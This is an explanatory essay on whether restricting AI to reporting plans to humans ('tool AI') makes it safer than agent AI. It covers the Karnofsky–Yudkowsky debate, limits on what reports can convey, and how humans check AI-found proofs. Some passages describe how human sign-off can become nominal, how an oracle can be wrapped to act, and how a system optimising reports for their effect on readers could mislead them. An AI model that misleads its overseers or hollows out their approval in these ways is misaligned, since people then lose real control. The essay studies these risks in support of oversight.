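# Tool AI and agent AI: whether reporting to humans limits an AI system enough to matter for safety

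## Tools, oracles and agents, and the argument between them

Tool AI works out options and displays them to a person, who decides what to do and then does it. Agent AI chooses actions and carries them out without a person deciding on each one. Some researchers have proposed tool AI as a safer way to use very capable systems, because a system that only reports its results cannot carry out a bad plan. Others have answered that limiting a system to reporting makes it so slow and weak that few developers would keep the limit for long, and that a person reading the report may be unable to tell a bad plan from a good one.

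The wiki of LessWrong, the web forum that hosted most of the early debate, credits the term "tool AI" to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute, objecting, among other things, that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

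His example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another; a user who likes it can print it or send it to a phone. The program does not drive the car, and nothing in its workings favours misleading the driver. Karnofsky put the contrast as two sets of instructions:

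- A tool (1) calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given the data it holds, and (2) summarises the calculation for the user: what the action is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions score well.
- An agent (1) makes the same calculation and (2) executes the action.

Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose which second step to write whenever they can separate it from the first, and that nearly all existing software allows this. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its leading candidates with a score beside each.

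A year earlier he had sketched such a program in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought well of the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) call it the "Google Maps AGI". Slightly tidied, it runs:

```
score = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())
best_value = minus infinity
for each action in all_possible_actions:
    outcome = prediction_function(action, data)
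    value = score(outcome)
    if value > best_value:
        best_value = value
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes, and Karnofsky assumed it would interpret the request about as well as a person does. The loop then goes through a fixed list of actions. For each action, `prediction_function` uses a fixed body of data, larger than anyone could read, to predict the outcome. The program scores that outcome and keeps the action if it scores higher than all the previous ones. `report` then breaks the best action into its parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions. To make an agent, a programmer would replace the last line with `execute(best_action)`.

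Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` had to do something existing people and computers couldn't. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named the same one. Tallinn wrote that a function able to predict anything would have to be as capable as an AGI, so all the potential problems were hidden inside it. Karnofsky considered the function only a calculation, since people also estimate what an action would cause without performing it.

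Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, found a different fault with the loop. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) pointed out that no program can try every possible action, and that even a route planner uses rules of thumb to skip most routes. The last line therefore receives a good action that this particular search happened to find, and what kind of action it is depends on the search method as well as on the user's wishes. He also thought that the harmless-looking `report` line hid a large part of the difficulty.

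Karnofsky told Tallinn that the program would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and that he feared a person using it to seize power more than he feared the program itself. His argument for tools is about accidents, in which a user with decent intentions receives a plan with terrible consequences.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Meanwhile, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was sorting advanced AI systems into classes for his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Tallinn passed three of these classes on to Karnofsky in 2011. The finished book has four classes, which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014).

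| Class | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and nothing else | Ask, then act on the answer or ignore it |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for another | Give each command |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own in the world, possibly towards distant objectives | Set it going |
| Tool | Computes without pursuing goals | Usually direct it throughout |

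Bostrom held that each of these classes could more or less imitate the others, so they differ less in what they could ultimately do than in how people try to control them. A genie or a sovereign might also offer a preview, describing an action before taking it. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, classifies oracles as genies whose only task is to answer questions.

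Grace suggested that the classes mix two separate properties. One is goal-directedness, the extent to which a system acts on a set of preferences. The other is oversight, the extent to which people have a continuing say in what it does. A system can run without oversight and still not be very goal-directed. Grace imagined a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes good popular books, with nobody supervising it and no aim beyond the next book.

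Bostrom defines a tool by goals alone, as "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour" (quoted by a reader in the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 16*, 2014). Karnofsky's tool has no aim of its own in writing its report, and it also leaves the action to a person. He distinguished it from two pictures of an oracle. In the first, which is how he read the institute's discussions, the oracle is a hostile agent locked in a box, and its keepers hope to control it by force. In the second, which he traced to his own exchange with Tallinn, the designers have given the oracle a carefully chosen goal, so that it tries to answer helpfully.

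The difference affects how the report could go wrong. A system trying to answer well must have some measure of a good answer, and if that measure depends on how readers respond, a misleading answer may score higher than a true one. Karnofsky's tool ranks actions by the user's measure, then prints the ranking by a fixed procedure that doesn't maximise anything. It may misunderstand a question and put the wrong action first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive the user deliberately. A commenter in the discussion of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) compared it to a function that takes a list of options with their values and returns the position of the highest-valued one, leaving the user to decide what to do next.

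In an older essay that both Karnofsky and Grace quote, Yudkowsky argued that a powerful question-answering system needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and how to think, and has to pick the right answer out of an enormous number of wrong ones. Karnofsky found the passage vague and thought it did not explain why ordinary software can search for good answers in tool mode every day. Yudkowsky continued to call Karnofsky's proposal a "planning Oracle".

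A system's outward behaviour is easier to define than what goes on inside it. Here, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions, whatever its internal workings, and a *planning oracle* answers with plans. A *tool* shows options to a person who decides and acts, while an *agent* can act without a person deciding on each action. The *report* is everything the system tells the person about its result: the answer, the reasons and the expected consequences. A planning oracle is a tool if a person decides what to do with its plans and carries them out, whether or not the system also has aims of its own.

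### Four familiar systems

A satnav is a clear example of a tool. It computes a route and announces the next turn, and the driver decides whether to take it. A self-driving car may contain the same route planner, but it is an agent because it also steers. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's critique drew this contrast and added that a car that comes when called is useful in a way that a system that only answers questions cannot be.

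A chatbot that only writes text is an oracle, and a planning oracle when someone asks it how to do something. Many chatbots also search the web. Karnofsky allowed a tool a small, fixed set of safe actions for gathering data, such as sending queries to Google, as long as it proposed any other action to its user. A chatbot that sends emails or buys tickets on its own initiative is an agent with respect to those actions.

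A coding assistant that asks before each command is harder to classify. It works out a command, shows it to the user, and runs it if the user agrees. Because the person decides and the machine acts, the assistant is something like Bostrom's genie with a preview. The safety argument depends on who decides, so the assistant belongs with the tools as long as its user keeps to *human sign-off*, the rule that nothing happens until a person has approved it. But if the user switches on automatic approval, the same model becomes an agent. The user can also approve one short command that starts an unread script of several thousand lines, which leaves everything beyond that command to the machine. Whether a system counts as a tool therefore depends on how people have connected it and how much each approval covers, rather than on the model itself.

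High-frequency trading programs, one of Yudkowsky's examples, place orders within microseconds without human approval. They are agents, though quite simple ones, since the definition doesn't require much intelligence. A commenter on Grace's summary said that failures of automated trading had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while bankers who trusted unsuitable mathematical models of risk may have cost the world hundreds of billions. The commenter gave no source for these figures, but the risk models were fully tools, because people decided how to act on their output.

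### The argument against tool AI

The case against relying on tools has five steps.

1. A tool's results have no effect until a person has read the report, decided and acted.
2. People can absorb and check only a small part of what a large computation has found, and they do it slowly.
3. A person with a tool therefore achieves less than an agent of the same ability.
4. Competition between companies, armies and states therefore favours those who use agents.
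5. Tool AI is therefore not a lasting route to safety.

Most of this was already in Tallinn's emails. He told Karnofsky that groups with rival systems would be under enormous pressure to cut the time a machine spends waiting for the next human interaction. Grace made the point more generally in *Superintelligence 16*, writing that if people are slow and scarce compared with AI systems, there may be strong pressure to automate every part of decision-making. Later, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen gave the fullest case that agents would outperform tools.

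The limit in the second step is the *reporting bottleneck*, meaning that a tool is only as useful as people's capacity to read, understand and check what it tells them. The limit gets tighter as the system has to stop more often. Grace observed that a machine that checked in once a day and did a vast number of tasks in between would lose little. If a person had to understand every choice the machine made about its internal resources, work could become extremely slow. She added that even a modest slowdown might leave supervised systems unable to compete, especially when the supervision exists mainly to prevent terrible but improbable disasters.

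Each "therefore" in the list depends on a further assumption. A person with a tool achieves less than an agent only if the person's contribution, such as knowing what he or she wants, does not make up for the delay. Competition favours agents only if their speed helps their users more than their mistakes harm them, which is more likely when the mistakes harm someone else. The short life of tools matters only if they need to last. One participant in the reading group thought that tool AI might be needed for only about ten years. The same participant doubted that people would be slow or scarce compared with the first human-level systems, which would probably occupy whole supercomputers.

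Karnofsky also replied to the argument from competition. He argued that a programmer who releases an AGI as an agent to get ahead is ignoring ordinary caution, and he saw no reason to expect such a person to apply a theory of safe agents either. He proposed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents at all. In the emails to Tallinn, he went further and argued that the first group with a working Google Maps AGI could ask it for decisive technologies and build them, without needing to let it act. If he was right, that group could win even if its tool were slower than an agent.

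The two sides also disagreed about how software normally works. Karnofsky thought that practically all software can run as a tool and usually does, so it was natural to expect the same of AGI. Yudkowsky answered that people notice the software they interact with and overlook the rest. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input. He argued that programmers involve a person mainly when the person can do something the machine cannot yet do.

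### The argument for it

The opposing case starts from the same interruption and counts it as a benefit.

1. A capable system will sometimes produce a plan that its users would reject if they understood it, because it misread the request, scored the outcomes wrongly or predicted them wrongly.
2. An agent carries such a plan out.
3. A tool shows the plan to a person first, and the person can refuse it.
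4. A refused plan does no harm, and it tells the developers what to correct.
5. A tool is therefore much safer than an agent of the same ability.

Stuart Armstrong (2012) concluded in *Tools versus agents* that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent. He imagined asking a system to prevent human suffering. It finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young. An agent might carry out the first, while a tool would list both and people would choose the second. But Armstrong objected that a real plan would be a list of small steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or writing to a certain politician, and its readers would depend on the summary to learn where the steps led.

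Karnofsky relied most on the fourth step. He believed that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He wrote that if the institute designed an agent with goals it believed were safe, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the argument, he would still put the chance of catastrophe on switching it on above 90%. He had no tight argument for the figure, and Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know such a thing in advance. But the estimate explains why Karnofsky valued a mode of operation that shows mistakes on a screen before they affect the world.

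In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky described how this might work if someone could build a practical approximation of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal general-purpose agent. The developers first write a program that computes the best policy, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects, but has no code for carrying it out. They run the program and examine the policy, changing the program until the policy looks safe and desirable. Then they put the policy into practice by other means. They repeat this cycle until they are confident that the program reliably produces good policies. Karnofsky allowed that more automation might then be in order, so even his scheme lets developers relax human review once they trust the program.

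### The step they share

Both arguments depend on what happens while a person reads the report. Opponents of tool AI focus on how long this takes, and supporters focus on how many bad plans it stops. The two need not rise and fall together, so a society that accepts more delay may not get more safety.

Suppose that a system takes one minute to find a plan and its user takes an hour to read the report. They get through one plan in 61 minutes, while an agent working at the same speed without review would find 61. The chance that the user catches a fault is the chance that the report discloses it multiplied by the chance that the user notices it once disclosed. If the report discloses one fault in ten and the user notices nine in ten of those disclosed, the review catches 9% of the bad plans. Reporting can therefore cause nearly all the delay of full human control while giving the user very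 little control or protection.

The reverse is also possible. Gwern notes, citing Bostrom, that people can easily check the answers to some problems, however hard those answers were to find. If a system claims to have split a large number into two factors, it need only state them, and anyone can multiply them and catch any wrong answer within seconds. So both arguments can hold for one kind of work and fail for another.

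Three of the following sections examine how much people can absorb and check: *What a report on a large computation can contain*, *How well people have understood results beyond their own reach* and *Using machines to help people check machines*. *What a human's approval of a report is worth* tests the supporters' belief that a reader will catch a bad plan, and *Predictors built to have no interest in how their answers are used* tests their belief that the report will be free of trickery. *How much performance is lost by waiting for a human decision* measures the gap between a person with a tool and an agent. The human step between an oracle's answers and any action is less secure than it looks, since a short "master" program, as Tallinn called it, could query the oracle and act on the answers; *How a reporting system becomes an acting one* covers this problem. *Whether the restriction survives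 competition between developers* examines the claim that competition favours agents, and the final section returns to whether tool AI can be a lasting route to safety.

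## What a report on a large computation can contain

Only the last line of Karnofsky's outline for a Google Maps AGI, `report(best_action)`, concerns what the user sees. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky objected that this line "isn't exactly a trivial step either". His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Suppose Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and a player asks why. A chess teacher might mention a weak king or a trapped bishop, but Deep Blue has only its search tree, which contains billions of possible move sequences and a score for the position at the end of each.

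IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, gives the machine's speed as 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, about the average time for a move in a tournament game. A person reading one position a second, day and night, would need more than 1,100 years to get through them. That person would still not know that the move was good, because most of the sequences stop before checkmate, at a position the machine scores by a formula. The full printout would show that the pawn move scores best under that formula, which the player would have to trust.

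Yudkowsky's other example was a planning oracle that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer. Nobody can work out by hand how a long chain of amino acids will fold, so the oracle's users can't confirm that the protein will take the intended shape, let alone that it will cure anyone.

Karnofsky agreed in the comments that it could be difficult to build an interface to a machine that represents the world in its own way, but he pointed out that programmers do it regularly. He gave the example of Google Maps. A dump of its calculations would mean nothing to him, but the route map shows him where the directions lead and roughly why. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it had recommended anything.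 Karnofsky suspected that the winning team had good displays for that purpose and had used them to improve the system, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had evidence of what the team could see.

Yudkowsky noted that AIXI, which Karnofsky had used to illustrate his scheme, predicts by combining a huge range of programs, each of which only has to predict the next piece of sensory data. One program might represent the world as atoms, another as something no physicist would recognise. A program may contain nothing that corresponds to "the user's house", so a fixed printing procedure would have nothing to print under that name. Google Maps avoids this difficulty because its designers decided in advance that its data would consist of roads, junctions and travel times. Karnofsky's Google Maps example is therefore good evidence about systems whose designers choose the representation, but much weaker evidence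 about systems that develop their own.

### Four kinds of content

A report can contain a bare answer, a certificate, an explanation and a forecast of consequences. A reader can confirm different things from each.

A *bare answer* is a result with nothing to support it. *The Science of Brute Force* (Heule and Kullmann, 2017) describes a search for the smallest *n* for which every red and blue colouring of the numbers from 1 to *n* contains six evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. After several months on multiple computer clusters and some specially built hardware, the researchers had the answer, 1,132, but no proof. A reader can see that the number is a plausible size, but otherwise has to trust the programs, the hardware and the way the researchers divided up the work.

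A *certificate* is extra information that lets a reader or a simple program confirm an answer without repeating the search for it, so nobody has to trust whoever or whatever found the answer. However, it covers only the exact statement it comes with. For example, a certificate that a bridge design can carry 40 tonnes doesn't show that it can carry a 60-tonne lorry.

An *explanation* lets a person see why an answer is right and apply the reason to new cases. Heule gives a small example in *Everything's Bigger in Texas*. The task is to colour the whole numbers red or blue so that no solution of *a* + *b* = *c* has all its numbers in one colour, where *a* and *b* may be equal. Colour 1 red. Then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. So 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. The task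 is therefore impossible from 5 onwards. The reader has confirmed every step and learned a method, which is to follow the forced colours until two clash. But most explanations of complicated results leave out steps, which the reader has to take on trust.

A *forecast of consequences* describes what will happen if somebody acts on the answer. The reader can check the data and the arithmetic, and can look up how earlier forecasts turned out. But people can check the forecast itself only afterwards, and even then they see only the result of the action they took, not what the alternatives would have led to.

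A forecast also has to be selective. Yudkowsky said that every action has a huge number of consequences, and that a user who wanted to hear them all would "be there forever". He imagined a plan that frees up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. Whether the forecast mentions the music depends on whether the system has learned that people value it. In his emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky expected users to examine the intermediate and final outcomes, add constraints and run the program again. That works well for consequences that the display shows or the user thinks to ask about. *What a human's approval of a report is worth* covers reports that omit harms.

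Most real reports mix the four kinds of content, and the mixture depends heavily on the subject:

| Result | What the reader can confirm | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A route | The roads connect, and their lengths add up to the stated total | The traffic forecast |
| A factorisation | The factors multiply to give the original number | Almost nothing |
| A chess move | The move is legal, and a short forced win works against every reply | The scores of unfinished positions |
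| A protein design | The DNA codes for the stated chain of amino acids | The folded shape, until a laboratory measures it, and the effect on patients, until a trial |
| An economic policy | The data are accurate and the sums are right | The model of how people will respond |

Protein designs have become easier to check since 2012. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predict the shapes of many proteins, so a reader can compare a new design with an independent prediction. The prediction is useful, but it also comes from a computation that the reader can't follow. A laboratory test is better evidence, and a tool's user can order one before treating any patients. Many economic policies can't be tested on a small scale first. A central bank, for example, can't try out an interest rate on a few households to see how it would affect the national price level.

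### Why some answers have short certificates

Complexity theory, which studies how much work problems require, helps to explain these differences. It groups yes-or-no questions into classes. In the class NP, every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Is there a route that visits all these towns in under 500 kilometres?" belongs to NP because anyone given such a route can check it by adding up the distances, though finding the route may take far longer.

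A "no" to the same question can't be certified by showing a single route, because one long route doesn't rule out a shorter one. Questions whose "no" answers have short certificates form the complementary class, co-NP. No known method gives short certificates for the "no" answers to every question in NP.

A report on a large computation can sometimes include a certificate, which lets the reader check the answer without repeating the computation. For example, a program that proposes the shortest road route between two towns can label each junction with its distance from the start. The reader, or a second program, then checks that the labels at the two ends of every road differ by no more than the length of that road. If every road passes, any route to a junction labelled 40 kilometres must be at least 40 kilometres long, so a 40-kilometre route to it is the shortest. The certificate is as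 long as the map, but checking it only requires going through the roads once, with no search.

Questions about factors also have certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers. To certify that 8,051 has no factor between 2 and 50, a report can state that 8,051 = 83 × 97 and that 83 and 97 are prime. Computers can quickly test whether a number is prime, even a very large one.

The same distinction affects planning. "This plan meets your requirements" is like a "yes" answer to an NP problem if the user can state the requirements exactly and test the plan against them. "This is the best plan" also contains a "no", because it means that no better plan exists. Karnofsky's program reports the action with the highest score, and for most large problems its user could at most confirm that the action was good. That may be enough, as when a patient has a cure and doesn't need proof that no cheaper one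 exists.

Some questions about games belong to a larger class, PSPACE, which contains every question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a computer can work out whether White can force checkmate within ten moves by examining one line of play, erasing it and using the same memory for the next. But a complete winning plan must include an answer to each of Black's replies. If Black always has 30 legal moves, a checkmate in two moves takes 30 lines to write out, a checkmate in five takes 810,000, and a checkmate in ten takes about 20 trillion. No one knows how to compress every such plan into a short certificate for a reader working alone. Debate between models, described in *Using machines to help people check machines*, is meant to get round this by having the reader follow only one disputed line.

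### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

One mathematical problem has both an answer that is easy to certify and one that is extremely hard to certify. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. From the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether all the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

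A colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 needs one bit for each number, or 978 bytes in total. The range contains 9,465 triples, and a computer can check all of them in a second. A person who spent ten seconds on each would finish in about 26 hours. Finding such a colouring takes about a minute on one processor, according to *The Science of Brute Force*.

Adding the number 7,825 creates only seven more triples. But showing that no colouring works any longer means ruling out all 2^7,825 of them, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The team's software divided the problem into a million parts and, in each, followed forced colours until they clashed, much as in the small puzzle above. That reduced the work to about a trillion (2^40) cases. The computation took about 35,000 processor-hours, or about two days on a cluster with 800 cores. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, about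 200 billion times as much space as the colouring.

Compression reduced the proof to 14 terabytes, which was still too large to share conveniently, so the team published a 68-gigabyte file that records how the software split up the problem. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000. This saves the reader little work, but the checker can be far simpler than the solver, whose settings the team had adjusted by hand until it ran fast enough. Three checkers, two of them from independent groups, have accepted the proof, and each has its own mathematical proof that it accepts only valid arguments. The reader also has to trust the program that turned the original question into a logical formula, but it has only 19 lines of code.

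So people can be very confident that the theorem is true without having any idea why. Heule and colleagues wrote that, to a human, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information".

They did extract a partial explanation. Swapping the two colours throughout a valid colouring gives another valid one, so they fixed the colour of one number and looked for numbers that then have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. They found 2,304. Of these, 5,180 and 5,865 are both red, and since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², the number 7,825 would have to be blue. But 625 and 7,800 are both blue, and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², so 7,825 would also have to be red. Anyone with a calculator can follow this argument, but nobody can check by hand the premise that those four numbers always have those colours. That premise is another "no", since it means that no valid colouring gives any of them a different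 colour. Short explanations of large computations often consist of a few steps that the reader can check, starting from a fact that only the computation supports.

### Results with no shorter account

Somebody may eventually find a short proof of a result first proved by a long computation, as happened with the Erdős discrepancy problem, which asks how evenly a sequence of +1s and −1s can balance. A computer settled one case with a proof of about a gigabyte, and Terence Tao later proved the general statement by ordinary mathematics, though the exact length at which balance fails in that one case, 1,161, still came from the computer. For the triples problem, the team left open in 2016 whether a human-readable proof exists, and Heule thought there might be none shorter than a terabyte.

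*The Science of Brute Force* calls a short statement "alien" if it has only very long proofs. Logicians can construct artificial examples with methods that go back to Kurt Gödel. Complexity theorists have also proved that some problems a computer can solve, given enough time, have no system of short certificates. In such cases, even the best writer could not produce a short report that proves the result.

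A counting argument gives the same result for data. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits but only 2^*n* − 1 shorter strings that could describe them, so every coding scheme leaves at least one string without a shorter description. No scheme can shorten even one string in a thousand by more than ten bits. If a trained system's knowledge of medicine consists partly of millions of small, unrelated facts, any summary has to leave most of them out.

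The program and its input are technically a short description of any computed result. "Run Deep Blue on this position for three minutes" fits on one line and fully specifies the 36 billion positions Deep Blue searches, but the reader would have to redo the computation to see them. A useful report has to be both short and quick to follow, and a result may allow one without the other.

Heule argues that people should be content with the bare fact when it comes with a certificate. If a computer can prove that one design for a critical system is safe, in a way that no human understands, and nobody can prove anything about the alternative, engineers should choose the first design. This is a good argument for certificates, and similar methods already help to verify computer hardware. But it applies only if the engineers can define "safe" precisely enough for a computer to prove it. They can do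 this for a rule that two trains never occupy the same section of track, but nobody has managed it for a rule that an economic plan should leave people better off.

Checking a huge proof can also yield some insight, because the checker records which of the original conditions the proof used. In hardware verification the list is often short, so engineers learn that large parts of the chip don't affect the property they are checking. But in colouring problems the proof tends to use a large share of the conditions, so people learn little from the list. Mathematicians have also had some success learning from proofs that AI systems found, which *How well people have understood results beyond their own reach* examines.

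### Bandwidth and judgement

Human reading and typing speeds are the most visible part of the reporting bottleneck. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed nearly a century of studies and concluded that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, types two words, or ten letters, a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that such a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which roughly matches the 1,024 possibilities that 10 bits can distinguish.

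The figure is a rough average. The study's table lists about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits, 13 for listening to English and 28 to 45 for reading it. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks, but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Reading a report and deciding what to do about it are conscious tasks, so the low figures apply.

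Even a very slow channel can carry a person's decision to a machine. At 10 bits a second, a person can send 36,000 bits in an hour, enough to pick one option out of 2^36,000, a number with more than 10,800 digits, as long as the person and the machine have agreed on how to number the options. Choosing one of a million plans takes 20 bits, or two seconds. A person could dictate the colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in 13 minutes.

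Most of the user's time goes into forming the decision, rather than entering it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, describes the 10 bits a second as the rate at which a person can remove uncertainty about the outcome of a task. A user who types a plan's number at random removes that uncertainty in two seconds but contributes no judgement. Reading a two-minute summary of each of the million plans first would take almost four years without a break. Better keyboards, or implants that read a decision directly from the brain, would speed up entering the number but not the reading.

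A person's reading speed is a tighter limit. Even at 45 bits a second, a person would need about 380 years to read the 68-gigabyte file for the triples proof. So machines have to select and rank results before people see them. A system can reduce a million plans to five, which its user can read in ten minutes. The user judges those five carefully but trusts the system's rejection of the other 999,995.

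This affects both sides of the argument over tool AI. People who worry about delay can't attribute it to the time it takes to say yes or no. A user who approves within two seconds may satisfy a human sign-off rule while providing almost none of the protection that supporters of tool AI expect from it.

### Who checks the summary

Choosing what to report is also difficult. Yudkowsky gave the example of an operating system allocating memory. A person can understand each allocation, but they happen too fast for anyone to watch more than a tiny fraction. Anyone who wants to see only the significant ones needs another program to identify them.

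A participant in the early forum debate applied this to Karnofsky's tool. The summary of a route can consist of distances and driving times. Summarising a plan that would change society beyond recognition would itself take a great deal of intelligence, because the summariser would have to describe an unfamiliar world in terms that present-day readers understand. The summariser would also not be a safe tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it would presumably give only one summary and no account of how it had arrived at it. A second summariser could supply that account, but it would need to be checked too.

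Karnofsky's fixed printing procedure would end the regress if it worked, because programmers could inspect it once and then rely on it. Yudkowsky doubted that it would work. He thought that people choose their words partly by working out what the listener will understand, and that a machine describing a complicated plan might have to do the same. Its designers could reward it for reports that readers find clear, but then the machine would be optimising partly for the report's effect on the reader. He borrowed a commenter's example to show how a scoring rule can go wrong here. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The highest-scoring answer is that death is certain and near, because the patient then dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. *Predictors built to have no interest in how their answers are used* covers attempts to remove that incentive.

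Certificates also end the regress, because the reader needs to trust only the checker and the translation of the question, however complicated the solver is. For the triples problem, the translation takes 19 lines. This works only if somebody can write the question down exactly. No comparable checker exists to confirm that a description of a future city mentions everything its residents would mind.

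People could instead test a summariser on plans whose results they already know, such as old road schemes and past tax reforms, and check whether its summaries include what turned out to matter. A good record would be a reason to trust it on similar plans, but a much weaker reason to trust it on plans unlike any that people have tried, where they would need the summary most.

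## How well people have understood results beyond their own reach

During 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for years. Mathematics is the cleanest test of whether people can understand such results, because a simple program can often confirm that a proof is correct, and readers then only have to work out why it is correct.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proof, told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain". According to him, a person who understands a result this way can work it out again from the central idea alone. His example was a claim that 131 times 137 is four million. Anyone who knows that the product of two odd numbers is always odd can reject this claim, and countless other wrong products, without a calculator.

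### Short answers and familiar ideas

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, was that a map built from polynomials can be undone by another polynomial map if a certain measure of how it stretches space has the same non-zero value everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample he had found with the company's model Fable 5. It was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. A reader can check that the measure is constant and non-zero, and then that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse. Even so, the mathematician Terence Tao thought the example needed explaining. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) lists his "digestion" of it, dated two days after the announcement.

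The year's work on 3SUM and shortest paths involved a longer argument. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The shortest-paths problem asks for the distance between every pair of *n* places in a network and takes about *n*³. Decades of research had produced only slight savings, and many researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponents. Anthropic's model Claude found an algorithm that lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) explain in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*. Nearly all the value is in the idea, and a user who received only the program would have gained almost nothing, because for a million numbers the 3SUM improvement saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overheads.

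The idea behind Claude's algorithm is fairly easy to describe. Both problems reduce to multiplying two large tables of numbers and reading off a small share of the entries in the result. Computing those entries one by one is slow, and fast multiplication methods also compute all the entries that aren't needed. Claude's algorithm takes a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same thing with other methods and failed. Coppersmith's method works because it relies on an unusually sparse algebraic identity.

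The two researchers simplified and strengthened the algorithm, then used it to speed up other tasks, such as comparing branching structures like folded RNA. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed the same month. By Buzzard's test, people understood this result very well, since they could use it to produce new ones. But the conditions were favourable. The ingredients were more than forty years old, and the readers were leading experts who had already tried the same approach. According to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), Anthropic had given them the result privately and paid them to write it up.

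### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October OpenAI released more than 370 results at once, without waiting for anyone to understand them. Aaronson wrote the next day that people appeared to have understood almost none of them.

Experts understood one of the most important AI results within two weeks. It proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected frequency. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It introduced no new concepts, and Dunn and his colleague Maksym Radziwiłł, who were among the people trying to understand it, had pioneered some of the techniques it relied on.

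OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture took longer to understand. The conjecture concerns systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns. It holds that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Dana Moshkovitz had worked on it since about 2009. She found OpenAI's paper so badly written, with irrelevant citations and claims throughout, that she couldn't read it without AI help. She spent nearly all her time on it for about three weeks, working with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, several other specialists and the model GPT-6 Astra. By 30 October she had given two talks offering a "mental map" of the proof and had identified its main innovation, a new kind of code, along with smaller tricks that could be useful elsewhere.

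Moshkovitz could fairly safely use a model, Astra, as a guide because the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If Astra misdescribed a step, Moshkovitz might waste an afternoon, but she would not believe a false theorem as a result.

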